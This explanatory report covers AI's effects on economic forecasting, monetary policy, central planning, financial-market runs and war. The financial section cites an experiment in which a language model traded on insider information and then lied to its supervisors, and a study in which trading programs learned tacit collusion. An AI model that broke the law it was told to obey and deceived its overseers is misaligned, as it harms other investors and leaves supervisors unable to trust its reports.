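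Many published successes are also hard to trust, because the model may have trained on data from the years it is supposed to predict, or on corrected figures that weren't available at the time. First estimates of GDP growth are often wrong by more than a percentage point at an annual rate. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026), in *MACROCAST*, avoided both problems by training a small model on artificial data, then adapting it using only the figures available at each date. In about 80% of cases, the model beat a simple rule that predicts each figure from its own last value. It also did better than two standard models that use many variables at once.

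### Do the forecasts work when the economy turns?

A forecast is most valuable just before a recession or a surge in inflation, which is also when past patterns are least reliable. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, tested its model BISTRO on the American inflation surge of 2021. According to *BISTRO: a general purpose oracle for macroeconomic time series*, by BIS (2026), the model's March forecast missed the surge. BIS also tested a simple statistical rule and the large general-purpose model from which it built BISTRO, and both missed the surge too. By June, when prices had begun to rise quickly, BISTRO correctly predicted that high inflation would last, while the other two predicted that it would fade.

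This success is weaker than it sounds because BISTRO's training data included 2021. BIS replies that the training data never labelled the series as inflation, and that a model that had memorised the surge would have predicted it exactly. In separate tests on years left out of training, BISTRO usually beat a simple benchmark, especially when forecasting a year ahead.

The ECB found a similar pattern for growth. *Short-term forecasting of euro area economic activity in an uncertain world* (Eraslan, Fabbri and Saiz, 2025) reports that a decision-tree model did better than the bank's standard models in 2022, a turbulent year, but slightly worse over the longer period from 2017. The official staff projections, which include expert judgement, were more accurate than the standard models. Carriero and colleagues cite research in which another AI model also had its largest advantage during crises.

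These results suggest that some AI models adapt to a shock faster than older models do, but there is little evidence that they can predict one. Similarly, conflict forecasts are better at tracking existing wars than at predicting new ones.

Even a small improvement in forecasts can matter for policy. Interest rates take a year or more to have their full effect on prices, so a central bank needs to forecast inflation as well as measure it. Under one common rule of thumb, the bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation. A forecast error of 0.2 points would shift the recommended rate by 0.3 points, slightly more than a typical rate change.

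### The AI Economist

Choosing a policy also requires predicting how people will respond to it. The best-known attempt to have AI do this is a tax experiment by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, which appeared in a journal the following year. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The learning took place at two levels:

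1. Simulated workers with different skills gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for money. Each worker learned to earn as much as possible after tax without working too hard.
2. A simulated government set income tax rates and shared out the revenue. It could see people's incomes and possessions but not their skills, and it learned to raise a chosen measure of social welfare.

Training the workers and the government at the same time is unstable, because each changes the problem the other has to solve. The workers therefore trained under random taxes before the government started to learn, and then the two adapted to each other.

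Zheng and colleagues compared the results with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple version that ignores the value of extra income to the rich, the best top tax rate is 1/(1 + *ae*), where *a* is larger when very high incomes are rarer and *e* measures how strongly people respond to tax. If *a* is 1.5 and *e* is 0.25, the best rate is 73%. If people respond twice as strongly, the best rate is 57%.

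*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the AI found nearly the same taxes as the formula in a one-period economy where the formula gives the right answer. The AI did better than the formula in the more complex simulation with wood and houses. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported a 16% gain on a score that multiplied equality by productivity. Some simulated workers learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years, but the AI's taxes still performed well.

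The experiment showed that AI can find good policies in a simulated economy too complicated to solve with a formula, but it did not show that they would work in a real country. The simulated workers could not emigrate, retire or vote the government out. The best policy also depends on what the government values, which more training cannot settle. For example, if one tax gives two people incomes of 10 and 100 and another gives them 40 and 60, the first produces more total income and the second leaves the poorer person better off.

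A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), applied the method to the COVID-19 pandemic. In its simulation, US governors chose restrictions and the federal government paid subsidies. The paper calls this a proof of concept and does not endorse using the resulting policies in the real world.

### Simulated central banks

Researchers have since used language models to imitate the committee that sets US interest rates. *MiniFed* (2024) simulates the committee's meetings in five stages. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (2025), agents see one another's decisions and revise their own over several rounds. In *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025), agents receive economic data and the Federal Reserve's reports on business conditions, then debate and vote. The system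 predicted the committee's decisions in 2023 and 2024 with 93.75% accuracy, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings.

That is less impressive than it looks. The committee left rates unchanged at nine of those meetings, so always predicting "no change" would have been right 56% of the time. Officials also usually signal their decisions beforehand. And since the meetings took place before the test, a language model's training data might have included the decisions.

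An AI that perfectly imitated the Federal Reserve would copy its mistakes. For example, the Fed kept its main rate near zero until March 2022, when inflation was already close to 8%. To show that an AI would set rates better, researchers would have to estimate what would have happened under different rates, which they cannot do from a record of correct predictions.

### Why past patterns fail when policy changes

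In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why such estimates often go wrong. People's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do, so a pattern that held under one policy may disappear under another. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

Suppose unemployment is normally 5%, and each percentage point of inflation above what people expect lowers it by half a point, because firms mistake rising prices for rising demand. For decades people have expected 2% inflation. In the occasional years when inflation reached 4%, unemployment fell to 4%. An AI trained on this history would learn that 4% inflation reduces unemployment, and might recommend it every year. But people would soon expect 4%, firms would no longer be fooled, and unemployment would return to 5% while inflation stayed at 4%.

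More data from the same period would not help, because the AI has described the past correctly. BIS warns of a related problem with BISTRO: anyone who used it to compare paths for interest rates would find higher rates associated with higher inflation. Higher rates actually tend to reduce inflation, but central banks raise them when prices are rising quickly, so the two have gone together in the past. When BISTRO used only the 12 years up to 2022, most of which had low inflation, it also predicted that rates would stay near zero however high inflation went. With data back to 1986, it predicted that rates would rise.

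Simulated people who adapt to policy, like the workers in the AI Economist, partly answer Lucas's critique, but they can respond only in ways their designers allowed. Language models could make their behaviour more varied, though these models also learned from people living under past policies.

### Would an AI keep its promises on inflation?

A central bank that understands all this still faces a temptation. Suppose it counts each percentage point of unemployment as a loss of 8 and adds the square of inflation's distance, in percentage points, from a 2% target. The rest of the economy works as in the last example.

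| People expect | The bank delivers | Unemployment | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% inflation | 2% inflation | 5% | 40 |
| 2% inflation | 4% inflation | 4% | 36 |
| 4% inflation | 4% inflation | 5% | 44 |
| 4% inflation | 2% inflation | 6% | 48 |

If people believe a promise of 2% inflation, the central bank does better by breaking it, because its loss is then 36 instead of 40. If they expect 4%, it does better by delivering 4%. People can work this out, so they expect 4% and the loss is 44. Everyone would prefer the loss of 40 that comes from a promise that is believed and kept. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this in 1977. It is a commitment problem like the ones that cause wars, except that a country can pass laws to bind its own central bank.

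Many countries have given their central banks an inflation target and protected the banks' officials from politicians who want a boom before an election. An AI with the same target would have no career to protect and no wish to please a president. It would also apply its rule the same way every time, if its designers made it do so.

But the government could still replace or reprogram the AI. If breaking the promise is worth 4 to the government, as in the table, the lost votes or legal trouble from changing the AI must outweigh that gain. Laws that protect the AI from such changes could also protect a human committee. Making the AI impossible to override would be unwise, since a pandemic or a banking collapse might require a response its designers never considered. But politicians could use any emergency exception when there is no emergency.

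An AI may even be less credible because it is hard to understand. Anyone can calculate the interest rate a simple published formula gives and notice if the bank departs from it. If a large neural network unexpectedly cuts rates, the public cannot easily tell whether it has detected a recession or someone has altered it. The bank could publish the model so others could run it, but traders might then look for ways to manipulate its input data. A simple rule with AI forecasts as one input would probably be more credible than an AI that sets rates itself.

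### Could a computer replace the market?

Some socialists have long believed that a planner could run an economy better than markets. Planning might also make the economy steadier, because a planner could keep factories open when private firms would cut production for fear that others were about to. In the 1930s, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a planning board could set prices and adjust them until supply matched demand.

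In 1945 Friedrich Hayek replied that the board could never obtain the information it needed. Much of that information is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is half empty today or what a regular customer likes. People often cannot put this knowledge into words, and it is out of date by the time it reaches the board. Market prices let people act on what they know without having to explain it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users use less of it without needing to know why.

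Lange answered in an essay published in 1967, after his death. He argued that a computer could solve the equations of an economy in less than a second, and that the market was an old-fashioned calculating device. He accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer, and he proposed leaving those to the market.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning because it can record knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and process far more of it in one place. A shopkeeper might once have known best who liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's headquarters can now learn this from sales data.

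In their model, a headquarters coordinates several local managers. Coordination multiplies the value of each manager's effort by λ, and α is the share of that value, before coordination, that a manager could produce without headquarters. As long as the managers' knowledge cannot leave their heads, it is better for them to own their shops, since ownership rewards them for learning about their customers. Once the knowledge can move, central ownership is better if

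λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of managers and *K* is the number of shops that headquarters has the capacity to coordinate. With ten managers and α at 0.2, a headquarters that can handle five shops needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 2.5. If AI lets it handle all ten, 1.24 is enough.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in retailing. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage in rare situations and where tastes are unusual. They also suggest that local decisions may work better in turbulent times, when quick reactions matter most, which would be a serious drawback of using central planning to steady the economy.

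Their examples are also companies that buy and sell in markets. Walmart's planners know what lorries and labour cost because other firms compete for them. If Walmart plans badly, it loses customers to its rivals. A planner for the whole economy would have no market prices to work from and no competitors.

### Computing a plan, learning what people want and getting honest answers

Lange's reply deals mainly with computing the plan. If an economy has 10 million products and the number of calculations needed is roughly the cube of that, or 10<sup>21</sup>, a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could finish in about four minutes. But bread in one town today is a different product from bread in another town next week. If each product came in 1,000 such versions, the same method would take nearly 8,000 years. Most products have little to do with one another, so shortcuts would reduce this time enormously,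 and computing power may not be the main obstacle for long.

Learning what people want is harder. A retailer learns it by watching what people buy at different prices. Replacing those prices with a plan would cut off the data used to train the planner, and people might behave differently under the new system. There is also no record of demand for a product that does not exist yet. In a column reprinted by Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he meant "cannot enter into statistics", which implies that even a very powerful language model could not capture it. This may be too pessimistic, because AI can learn from conversations, images and other records that Hayek would not have counted as statistics.

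Even a planner that could understand every answer would need people to tell the truth. Suppose a factory can make 100 machines a month, and its manager earns a bonus for each machine above the target. A manager who reports the true capacity will get a target of 100 and no bonus, while one who reports 70 can earn a bonus on 30 machines. Sensors could catch some lies, but they cannot easily show how much a factory would produce if its staff tried harder.

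A planner can give people a financial reason to tell the truth. Suppose two factories want the same lorry, which is worth 60 to one and 50 to the other. The planner asks each factory what the lorry is worth to it, gives the lorry to the higher bidder and charges it the other's bid. The first factory gets the lorry and pays 50. If the second had claimed 70, it would have paid 60 for something worth only 50 to it. But this payment is a price, and the planner has had to run a small market to learn the factories' values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies here, so when people can refuse to take part, even an ideal planner may need a subsidy to find every worthwhile trade.

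Central planning would also concentrate mistakes. If 100 equally large firms each misjudge demand by about 10%, and their mistakes are independent, the total is off by only about 1%, whereas a single planner's 10% mistake would put the whole economy off by 10%. Markets do not always provide this protection, because firms often make the same mistake, as banks did before 2008, but a single plan cannot provide it. Even setting aside who would control the planner, AI seems more likely to extend planning inside large firms than to replace the markets between them.

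### Job loss and falling demand

AI could also cause a recession. Suppose firms replace workers whose wages add up to 2% of GDP, and the savings go to the firms' owners. If the workers cut their spending by 80% of their lost pay and the owners spend 30% of their gains, total spending falls by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1% of GDP. Other firms then lose customers and may lay off their own staff. If government benefits replaced half of the lost wages, spending would fall by only 0.2% of GDP, at least while the government could borrow to fund them.

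Lower prices and new investment could make up for some of the lost demand, and workers would eventually find other jobs, but the harm would depend largely on how quickly AI replaced them. Lane (2026), in *AI and the euro area economy*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which reshaped whole industries. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, which gave workers time to adjust. The United States lost about 6% of its jobs in the two years after the start of 2008, during its worst recession since the 1930s. AI could do similar damage if it replaced workers that quickly and new jobs took years to appear.

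If AI put people out of work, a central bank could respond more easily than it can to an oil shock, which raises prices while reducing output. AI would tend to lower costs, so the bank could cut interest rates with less fear of inflation. But it might not be able to cut them enough, since rates cannot go far below zero. Cheaper loans might also lead firms to buy more AI instead of hiring people. Benefits or tax cuts for people who have lost work would help more directly, although governments that rely on taxing wages would have less money to pay for them.

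The early evidence is mixed and does not show a recession caused by AI. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Total employment was still growing. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or working hours in eleven exposed occupations in Denmark. Both studies cover weaker systems than firms can buy now, so they provide little evidence about what might happen next.

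Forecasters may not get much warning. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested were no better than economists at estimating employment, and past recessions had different causes. A government could prepare without a precise forecast by setting unemployment benefits to rise automatically when job losses pass a certain level. The AI investment boom and the financial system could cause further shocks.

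AI can make economies steadier only if the instability comes from missing information or poor judgement, the AI still works when past patterns no longer hold, and governments gain from following its advice. As of December 2026, AI improves some estimates of current economic conditions, but there is little evidence that it can predict turning points or set policy better than people do, and it may itself cause instability.

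## Financial markets run partly by AI

Banks and investment funds already use AI to judge risks, manage their cash and help choose trades. A mistake by one firm usually hurts only that firm, so regulators worry more about systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system brings down the whole. AI could change this risk because it affects how firms react to one another when markets fall.

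### Why a sound borrower can face a run

Suppose many banks lend to the same investment fund, and each has to decide whether to renew its loan. The fund can repay a few banks, but if too many decline to renew at once, it must sell its assets cheaply and will fail. The table shows what one bank gains or loses.

| | Few others leave | Too many others leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | 6 | −4 |
| **Leave in time** | 0 | 0 |

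A bank does best by staying if the others stay, and by leaving first if they leave. If it puts the chance of a collapse at *q*, staying is worth 6 − 10*q* on average, so it leaves once *q* is above 60%, even if it thinks the fund is sound.

A fund can survive some banks withdrawing their money as long as others stay, and some usually do when the banks have different information. Banks that read the same data can all lose confidence at once, and if they can also withdraw within seconds, the money is gone before the fund can raise cash or the central bank can help.

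### Danielsson and Uthemann's model

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, apply a standard theory of runs to a market that includes AI. It works like this:

1. A share μ of investors are AI systems and the rest are people. Each chooses to stay or to run, which means selling assets or withdrawing funding.
2. The financial system has a strength θ. A crisis happens if the share of investors who run is at least θ.
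3. Staying costs *c* and earns *b* if there is no crisis. Running earns 0. The table above uses *b* = 10 and *c* = 4.
4. Nobody knows θ exactly or what the others will do. Each investor has a private estimate of θ and runs if the estimate is too low.

An investor on the verge of running cannot tell whether most others are more or less worried than it is, so it treats every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, and staying is worth *b*θ − *c*. This is zero when θ = *c*/*b*, or 0.4 in the example. A crisis happens whenever θ, the strength of the system, is below that value.

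AI changes three things. First, it gives investors more accurate estimates of the system's strength, which leaves the threshold at 0.4 but makes behaviour near it more extreme. If private estimates are wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely, 30% of investors run needlessly at a strength of 0.42 and the system survives. At 0.36, 60% run and it collapses. If AI cuts the largest error to 0.01, nobody runs at 0.42 and everybody runs at 0.36.

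AI systems may also rely on the same public information. When public information is precise enough compared with private estimates, the same conditions can lead to either calm or a run, depending on what investors expect of one another. A false report could then start a run even if few investors believed it, because each knows that the others have seen it too.

The third change is speed. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that an AI system that tries to run always gets out, while a person succeeds only with probability *p*. The threshold becomes

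θ* = (*c*/*b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

If people get out half the time, the threshold is 0.2 in a market without AI, 0.3 when half the investors are AI and 0.4 when all of them are. If every strength from 0 to 1 is equally likely, replacing all the human investors with AI doubles the chance of a crisis from 20% to 40%, because the people who were too slow to leave had been protecting the system.

These percentages illustrate the formula and are not forecasts. Danielsson and Uthemann do not estimate μ, *p* or the likelihood of a crisis from data. They assume that investors are rational and all face the same costs and benefits. They also take the strength of the system as given, although AI could raise it by helping banks manage cash or lower it by encouraging them to borrow more.

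The model explains why runs could become more complete, and so more severe. It does not show how long they would last, because everyone in it decides only once. The prediction that crises will take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks comes from a separate argument, which is that each firm wants its AI to sell first because the first seller gets the best price.

### Smaller swings and larger crashes

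The same speed and accuracy can steady a market after a small shock. If AI systems correctly predict that a fall in prices won't become a crisis, they keep their assets or buy what frightened people are selling. If they predict a crisis, each tries to sell before the others. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to reduce everyday price swings but make extreme ones worse.

Calm markets can also encourage firms to take more risk. Suppose a fund limits its typical daily loss to 10% of its own money. If prices usually move by 2% a day, it can hold assets worth five times its own money. If AI halves the usual movement to 1%, the fund can hold ten times its own money under the same rule. A 10% fall in prices would then cost the fund all its money instead of half.

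Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) warn in the policy brief *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* that central banks could see calm markets and wrongly conclude that AI was making the system safer. They also expect firms to trust AI with larger decisions after it does well at routine ones, even though it is least reliable in a crisis. Before the 2008 crisis, much of the data that would have revealed the dangers did not exist, and regulators could not legally combine some of the data that did.

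Older trading programs provide some evidence for this pattern. Research that Danielsson and Uthemann cite found that automated trading generally makes it easier to buy and sell in normal conditions, but that high-frequency traders struggle when many assets suffer shocks at once.

### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of large American companies, already down that day, fell about 600 more points in five minutes. It regained most of that within about twenty minutes. US regulators found that an investment firm had used a program to sell $4.1 billion of share-index futures at a pace that rose with trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Many automated traders then stopped trading, and a few shares briefly sold for a cent. The futures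 price began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

The crash shows that programs can turn an ordinary sale into a collapse before people understand what is happening. It is weaker evidence about financial crises. Nothing had changed at the companies whose shares fell, so buyers soon returned, and no major bank failed. A fund that has sold its assets cheaply to repay its lenders cannot recover so easily.

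The programs of 2010 were also simple and did not learn. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that trading halts have contained crashes caused by such programs, but doubt that halts will work as well on AI. A system that predicts a halt when prices fall by 7% has a reason to sell when they have fallen by 6%, or to move its selling to a market that is still open.

### Many firms, few models

Only the largest financial firms can afford to build advanced AI models. Other firms will probably buy them from a few suppliers and use the same data providers, such as Bloomberg and S&P Global. A pension fund and a hedge fund might then sell at the same time even though they have different aims.

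Suppose each AI model wrongly tells its users to sell on 5% of days, and a crisis follows if at least 40% of investors sell. If everyone uses one model, a crisis happens one day in 20. If investors are divided equally among ten models that make independent mistakes, at least four must fail on the same day, which happens about one day in 1,000. But adding only a second model can make the market less safe. If half of investors use each, a mistake by either is enough to cause a crisis, which happens almost one day in 10.

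The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, notes that firms rely on a few critical AI suppliers that are difficult to replace. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports the FSB's finding that regulators were at an "early stage" in tracking the risks from AI. Regulators found it especially hard to measure whether AI was making firms trade alike, and the effect of shared suppliers on prices remains unclear.

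### Trading systems that learn to collude

AI traders could also make markets less reliable by learning not to compete. Suppose only two traders know that a share is worth $12 more than its price, and each block of shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys four blocks. The price rises by $8, leaving a gain of $4 on each share, so each trader makes 4 × 4 = 16 (in dollars times the number of shares in a block). If each buys only three blocks, the price rises by $6 and each makes 3 × 6 = 18. But either could then make 20 by buying a fourth block, leaving the other with 15.

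People usually need to communicate to keep such an arrangement going. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether simple learning programs could do it without communicating. In the main simulations, two programs that knew an asset's true value traded repeatedly with uninformed investors and a dealer who set the price. The programs used reinforcement learning, the method behind the AI Economist. They were not told to cooperate, but they earned higher profits than competition would have allowed.

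They did this in two ways. In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored the asset's true value, each program learned to place small orders while the price stayed near the expected level. If the price moved too far, which suggested that the other program had bought more, both traded aggressively for a while. This punishment made breaking the pattern unprofitable.

When random trading was heavy, the programs colluded by mistake. A program that happened to lose money on a large order would avoid large orders afterwards, so it never corrected its low estimate of their profit. A program that got lucky with an order would repeat it until its estimate became realistic. Large orders have more variable results, so the programs gradually stopped placing them. Dou and Goldstein call this "artificial stupidity" in Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, an interview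 with their university.

In both cases, prices tracked the asset's true value less closely, and it became harder to trade without moving the price. These effects could hide growing problems and make a later sell-off worse, though the study did not simulate a crisis.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement and that these programs had none. The objection is relevant to whether anyone has broken the law, but it matters less to other investors, who lose money either way.

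A better reason for caution is that the programs took from about 20 million to 50 billion rounds of trading to settle on a strategy. At one round a second, day and night, this would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years. Real markets would change long before then, although firms could train programs faster in simulations. The programs were also identical, which helps collusion but is not essential to it. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not claim to have found such collusion in a real market.

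### Finding ways around the rules

Financial rules cannot describe every possible contract, and AI could search for the gaps. Suppose a bank with capital of 5 holds assets of 100, the most a rule allows. It sells assets worth 5 and signs a derivative contract that the rule counts as 5 but that gains and loses as much as assets worth 50. Its recorded total is still 100, but its real exposure is 145. A 4% fall in prices would have cost the bank 4 before the switch, but would now cost it 5.8, more than all its capital.

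Danielsson and Uthemann warn that firms could use AI to find contracts like this, but they cite no case of a firm doing so. People have long used derivatives to avoid limits on borrowing. AI would let more firms do it, and regulators who depend on periodic reports and meetings could take months to notice.

AI may also break rules that its owner wants it to obey. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to make profits and comply with securities law. When the model received confidential information, it traded illegally on that information and then lied to its supervisors. Fines and prison sentences do not deter a program directly, but they give its owner a reason to prevent violations, provided regulators can detect them and hold the owner responsible.

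### What could stop a run at machine speed?

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks and regulators use AI too. An authority's system could look for firms with similar weaknesses and quickly compare possible responses to a run. Several authorities could train a system together without exchanging data, because each would train it on its own computers and share only the resulting model. The system still could not learn from data that nobody had collected. They also expect authorities to depend on private suppliers for the technology, so a central bank's AI might miss the same risks as the firms it monitors.

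Another proposal is to connect the authority's AI directly to the AI systems of private firms. A central bank could ask every system what it would sell if share prices fell by 10%. If the combined sales would push prices down another 5%, the bank would ask again about a 15% fall, and continue until the answers stopped changing. It could test an emergency loan the same way before making one. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with people at financial firms, but direct links would make it much faster.

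In a run, the answers would be useful only if they were honest. A bank might exaggerate how much it would sell to get help, or promise to stay calm to avoid closer supervision. The questions could also reveal what the central bank was planning. Regulators could compare each firm's answers with what it later did, but serious runs are too rare to allow many such checks. The links would need strong protection, since an attacker with access could send false questions to every large firm at once.

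Automatic lending would act most directly on the run. A central bank would promise to lend whenever a chosen indicator, such as a fall in bond prices, passed a set level. If this cut a bank's loss from staying invested during a crisis from 4 to 1 in the earlier example, and every investor could get out in time, the threshold would fall from 0.4 to 1/7 (about 0.14). The system could then be much weaker before a run began. If everyone believed the promise, it might prevent the run without the central bank lending anything.

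Like any expected rescue, central bank lending triggered by falling prices could lead firms to take more risk, perhaps enough to cancel the benefit. A trader might even push prices down to trigger the lending. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest requiring collateral worth more than the loan, for example lending 90 against bonds worth 100. This would protect the central bank unless the bonds lost more than a tenth of their value. A trigger based on prices alone might also go off in a flash crash, when a pause in trading would be enough.

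Authorities would probably need both trading halts and emergency lending. A halt gives people time to think, but a bank whose lenders want their money back still needs cash. Emergency lending provides that cash but does not correct a faulty program that keeps selling.

### How far regulators have got

Financial firms still restrict most of their AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks as well as give advice. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), 80% of firms that answered a full survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within set limits, and only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the functions most important to the financial system. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way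 off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reports that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep people in their jobs for a while.

The Bank of England has begun testing what could happen if this changes. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned in June 2026 that AI agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded alike, as reported in The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). In Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are having AI agents manage investments in simulated markets. now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that the two institutions were working with Germany's Bundesbank to study herding, and that officials were considering trading halts and kill switches for faulty AI.

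A committee of British MPs had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank denied, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The FSB has since published 12 practices for using AI responsibly, including testing, management oversight and incident handling. These may make individual firms safer, but a run can happen even when every firm's AI is working as intended. There is no public sign that any authority has built direct links to private trading systems or a lending facility designed for runs at machine speed.

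### The AI investment boom

AI could cause a financial crisis even if no AI system ever made a trade. Investors have paid high prices for shares in AI companies, and lenders have financed data centres that will pay for themselves only if demand for AI keeps growing. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that prices of shares and other risky assets were well above its models' estimates of their value. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, a speech at a central banking conference in June 2026, the IMF's Tobias Adrian treated the valuation of AI companies as a separate question from how AI is changing finance (Adrian 2026).

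Debt makes the boom more dangerous. By October 2026 the Bank of England had counted about $450 billion of AI-related debt issued that year (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports higher sales, but nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. If the AI company then fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

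Investors who borrow to buy shares can spread the losses further. Suppose a fund puts in 20 of its own money, borrows 80 and buys shares worth 100. After a 10% fall, it has shares worth 90 but only 10 of its own money. To return to holding shares worth five times its own money, it must sell 40 of them by value. Its sales push prices down for other funds, which may have to sell too. If AI carries out those sales within seconds, a disappointing year for AI companies could become the kind of run Danielsson and Uthemann describe.

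The Bank of England found a significant increase in this kind of borrowing in share markets by July, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the FSB, warned in August that borrowing was interacting with high prices and concentrated markets (FSB, 2026). He also warned that the most advanced AI models could increase the risk of cyberattacks. An attack that took a bank offline could start a run if customers could not tell whether their money was safe.

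Bailey said in November that AI investment was helping the British economy but could threaten stability if profits disappointed or arrived late, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The Bank of England's November report found that the British financial system had coped well with repeated swings in expectations about AI companies, but the Bank also thought it increasingly likely that trouble in one market would spread to others. These assessments don't show when the AI boom will end, or whether it will end in a crash.

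Whether AI makes finance more stable depends on how reliable it is in a crisis, whether firms benefit from using it cautiously, and whether its speed and firms' use of the same models make runs worse. As of December 2026, limits on what AI agents may do keep the danger from automated trading fairly low. But the AI investment boom is already a risk, and regulators are not ready for a run that moves faster than people can respond.

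## Who gains from war, and who would misuse the tools

AI can help keep the peace only if someone with power wants to use it that way. Leaders may be less interested in doing so if AI makes war cheaper, or if they profit from a war that other people pay for. Criminals and armed groups could also misuse tools built for peace.

### If war becomes cheaper

In the earlier example of Fearon's model, A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would cost A 0.10 and B 0.15, so both sides would prefer any settlement that gave A between 0.50 and 0.75 to fighting. If AI cut each side's cost to 0.02, perhaps because machines did most of the fighting, this bargaining range would shrink to 0.58–0.62.

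A settlement still exists, but a small misjudgement can now prevent it. At the old costs, A could rate its own chances of winning up to 25 percentage points higher than B rated them before war became unavoidable. The limit is now four points. A modest advantage to striking first would also prevent a settlement. If A would win with probability 0.65 by attacking first and 0.55 if B attacked first, the gap of 0.10 is smaller than the old combined cost of 0.25 but larger than the new one of 0.04.

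Lowering the cost of war also makes a side more willing to risk war by making a low offer. In the earlier example, B does not know whether A is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning a prize of 100, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. When war costs each side 10, B gambles on a low offer only if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below 60%. That threshold rises to 88% when war costs each side 2. If B correctly estimates the chance at 70%, the drop in cost from 10 to 2 raises the risk of war from zero to 70%.

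Each of these wars would destroy 4 instead of 20. If B puts the chance that A is strong at 30%, it gambles however destructive war is, so the expected damage falls from 6 to 1.2. At 70%, the expected damage rises from 0 to 2.8. Less destructive war is therefore not always worse overall, but the calculation includes only losses that the two governments care about, so it omits civilian deaths that neither government minds.

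New weapons may also lower one side's costs and raise the other's. If A's cost fell to 0.02 but B's rose to 0.30, the range would widen to 0.58–0.90. B would have more reason to give in, and A more reason to demand a lot.

### What drones have changed so far

Drones are the best available test, because they let a government use force without risking a pilot. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reviews research showing that American presidents, officials and voters are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. But Lin-Greenberg argues that drones also make it easier for a government to show restraint when its aircraft are attacked. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

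To test the idea, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and three that it had a crew of four, all of whom had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all of the others did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, this split would have had a one in 35 chance of occurring. A survey experiment with military officers also supported the theory.

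Drones could therefore cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous. Suppose half of all attacks on crewed aircraft lead to retaliatory strikes, compared with a tenth of attacks on drones. Using drones instead would reduce strikes as long as it led to fewer than five times as many attacks. Nobody knows the real ratio, and Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response. The wargames also provide little evidence about what happens once a war has started.

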